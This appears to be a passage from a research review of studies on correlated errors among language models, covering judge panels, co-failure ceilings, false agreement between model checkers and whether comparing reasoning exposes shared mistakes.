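Other studies find that models make the same mistakes as people, as one would expect if they had learned those mistakes from human writing. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model tested answered incorrectly, it chose the wrong option most popular with students 51.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the largest model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that mistakes in everyday reasoning are consistent across many models, even on individual questions, and often resemble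 human mistakes.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts particular fallacies. A larger share of the more capable models' errors matched the predictions. This may be one reason why better models make more similar errors, because they make fewer random mistakes and most of those that remain are ones people also make. But the models may not have copied these mistakes from people, since a misleading word in a question could cause both to make the same mistake independently.

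*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It lists overlapping data, similar tuning and similar architecture as possible causes but does not test them. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, the correlations overstate what the models share. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

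In a preliminary analysis of the causes, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of their trend. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that tuning plays some part. Mamba models, which have a different internal design, did not seem different enough to solve the problem. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on overlapping and on separate collections of text, then compare their mistakes.

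### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailing, contradictory or neutral. The majority choice of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey research:

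effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. For this panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. If new judges had the same average correlation with the others, even an unlimited panel would have only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

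Sentence pairs like these are often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. The published counts imply that they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and disagreed on the other 22. Comparing answers would miss only the 29. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, so 9.1% of their unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

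### When every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses *β* for the share of questions that no model in a panel answers correctly. A vote, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, can be right on at most 1 − *β* of the questions, a limit Chen calls the *co-failure ceiling*.

Correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal this ceiling when there are three or more models. Suppose that models A, B and C answer four questions, and compare two possible patterns of errors:

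| Question | Models that are wrong in pattern X | Models that are wrong in pattern Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair of models is wrong together on one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are the same. But the ceiling is 100% for pattern X, where the three models never all fail on the same question, and 75% for pattern Y, where all three fail on question 1.

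Chen measured *β* for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. With so few such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%.

How often models all fail on the same question also depends on the question's format. When a pool of models answered 79 science questions from GPQA with the answer options shown, every question had at least one model that got it right. When the models answered the same questions without options, they all failed on 10. Some of the difference is probably due to luck, since a large group of models guessing among four options will often include one that guesses correctly.

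The ceiling applies only to choosing an answer. When every model is wrong but they give different answers, a checker can still detect the error and send the question to a person. It misses only the errors on which the models agree.

### How much a second model exposes

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies a simpler case in which two models each accept or reject the same claims. *False agreement* occurs when both accept a false claim. Its rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how strongly their errors correlate.

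For each false claim, let *E*₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the models' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the two errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

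Cov(*E*₁, *E*₂) = FA − *p*₁*p*₂.

The covariance also equals the correlation, *ρ*, times the two standard deviations. For a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

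Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, the second term is 0.26 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 1.7%, and false agreement rises to about 2.2%. It can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts no more than that. These are the results for 1,000 false claims, of which the better model accepts 50:

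| Correlation between errors | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 43% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 50 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.26 more than quadruples the number of errors that both models miss, because independent errors would rarely coincide.

### Pairs of opposite claims

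Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

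In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is therefore 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%.

The method misses the other four because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *flip*. A model that accepts "61 is larger than 72" and rejects "61 is smaller than 72" is wrong but consistent. When both models flip the same pair, their verdicts match, just as they would if both models were right. If a model rarely contradicts itself, most of its errors are flips, so the floor can be close to zero even when false agreement is common.

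Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on 15 downloadable models from five families. The models tended to answer "yes" too often, which made contradictions easy to find. With a correction for this tendency, the method certified between 30% and 78% of the false agreements, depending on the dataset. The method also depends on pairing statements that are real opposites. "Some patients improved" and "some patients did not improve" can both be true, so a model that accepts both has made no mistake.

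### Mixing model families

Choosing models from different developers is the usual way to avoid shared errors. It does lower the correlation, but not by much:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, on maths and science benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, on a mix of benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli, on pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, on true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

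The figures from Gorbett and colleagues come from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the rate of false agreement was 9.8% of false claims for models of the same family and 8.9% for models of different families. With another kind, it was 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a family.

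The formula helps explain why. Suppose the model with the 5% error rate has a partner from the same family with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.36. False agreement is then 2.9%. Replacing the partner with a model from another family could lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new partner accepts 15% of false claims, false agreement is still 2.8%, because the partner's lower accuracy almost cancels the benefit of its different errors.

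Model family also doesn't reliably predict which models make similar errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3.

Mixing models can still help when they are similarly accurate. In one of Chen's tests, a vote among three different models of similar quality beat a vote among three answers sampled from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the models varied in quality, voting usually did worse than the best member alone. Liu found a gain of 12 to 17 points from mixing equally accurate models on AIME 2024, but almost none on AIME 2025 or GPQA. A developer who wants independent checks should measure how often particular models share errors on similar questions, rather than assume that models from different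 brands make different errors.

### Whether reasons escape the problem

Comparing reasons can expose a shared wrong answer only if the models give different reasons for it. If two models have both wrongly learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, both may cite its low density and its use in aircraft. Their answers and reasons match, so comparing either would not reveal the error. But models can also share an answer and invent their reasons separately. For example, replies from GPT-3.5 all wrongly said that 3691 is not prime but named different divisors, so comparing their reasons would catch the error.

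The value of comparing reasons therefore depends on how often they match when both models are wrong. Let *m* be the share of false agreements with matching reasons, and suppose a checker flags all the others. The two comparisons together then expose

1 − *m* × FA / min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

of the better model's errors. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.26, the better model makes 50 errors. Comparing answers exposes 28 of them and leaves 22:

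| Share of false agreements with matching reasons (*m*) | Further errors that comparing reasons exposes | Total exposed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 48 (96%) |
| 50% | 11 | 39 (78%) |
| 90% | 2 | 30 (60%) |

These values of *m* are invented, and the table ignores the false alarms from right answers with mismatched reasons.

The closest thing to a measurement of *m* across separately trained models is Liu's examination of the unanimous errors four models made on GPQA. After setting aside two grading mistakes, Liu judged that the models had failed for the same reason in all four remaining cases. Two of these are the questions about units and a spectral line described earlier. On the third, about a particle accelerator, all four models set up the calculation in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the official answer was 3,536. On the fourth, about a fluorine compound, they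 all identified the compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

Four cases are too few to estimate a rate. If only half of all shared errors had matching reasons, all four cases would still match about 6% of the time. The cases also depend on one researcher's interpretation, and a shared choice of units is not quite a shared false belief. Still, the cases fit the evidence from repeated samples of one model, in which solutions with the same wrong answer tended to contain the same mistake.

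Having models write out their reasoning doesn't seem to make their errors more independent. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. But the experiment compared only the final labels, so it doesn't show whether the judges reasoned alike.

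Gorbett and colleagues tested whether probes of models' internal states make more independent errors than the models' outputs do. When they adjusted the outputs to accept claims as often as the probes did, false agreement was 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that models that give the same wrong output often share an internal error too. But the study didn't test rationales, because the probes gave only verdicts on claims and the models didn't write any reasons.

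The same study suggests that a more accurate checker may be more useful than a second opinion. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims that both had accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 on new ones. Using both models' activations worked no better than using only those of the more informative model. Probes trained simply to distinguish true claims from false ones did better on the familiar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.90.

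However, some evidence suggests that models may give different reasons for the same wrong answer. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine questions about short passages without the passages themselves. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, leaving only the options, the model still strongly preferred some of them. Bradley suggests that different models may share such preferences. If so, two models could choose the same option because of its wording. They would then have to invent reasons for it, and those reasons might well differ.

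Different models also tend to write their reasoning in recognisably different ways. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a method that identified, with 80% to 100% accuracy, which of two models had written a piece of reasoning, across 12 models on maths, science and coding tasks. Models with different habits, such as checking their work at different points, can still make the same mistake because they rely on the same false fact. These habits may also make their reasoning harder to compare, because they add differences unrelated to errors.

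Judges that compare reasons can share errors too. In one task, Kohli's panel decided whether two statements contradict each other. The human majority labeled only 16.5% of the pairs as contradictions, but when all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction. A judge comparing two rationales might therefore report conflicts that most people wouldn't see, and a second judge would often make the same mistake.

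Goel and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions because existing measures of similarity between free texts are too sensitive to wording and style. They call for measures that work on written reasoning. Researchers could start with solutions in which experts have already marked the first false step, such as the physics solutions from three separately trained models that Yeadon and colleagues collected. For each question that two models answered wrongly in the same way, researchers could check whether the models also made the same false claim. The share of these questions on which they did would be a direct estimate of *m*.
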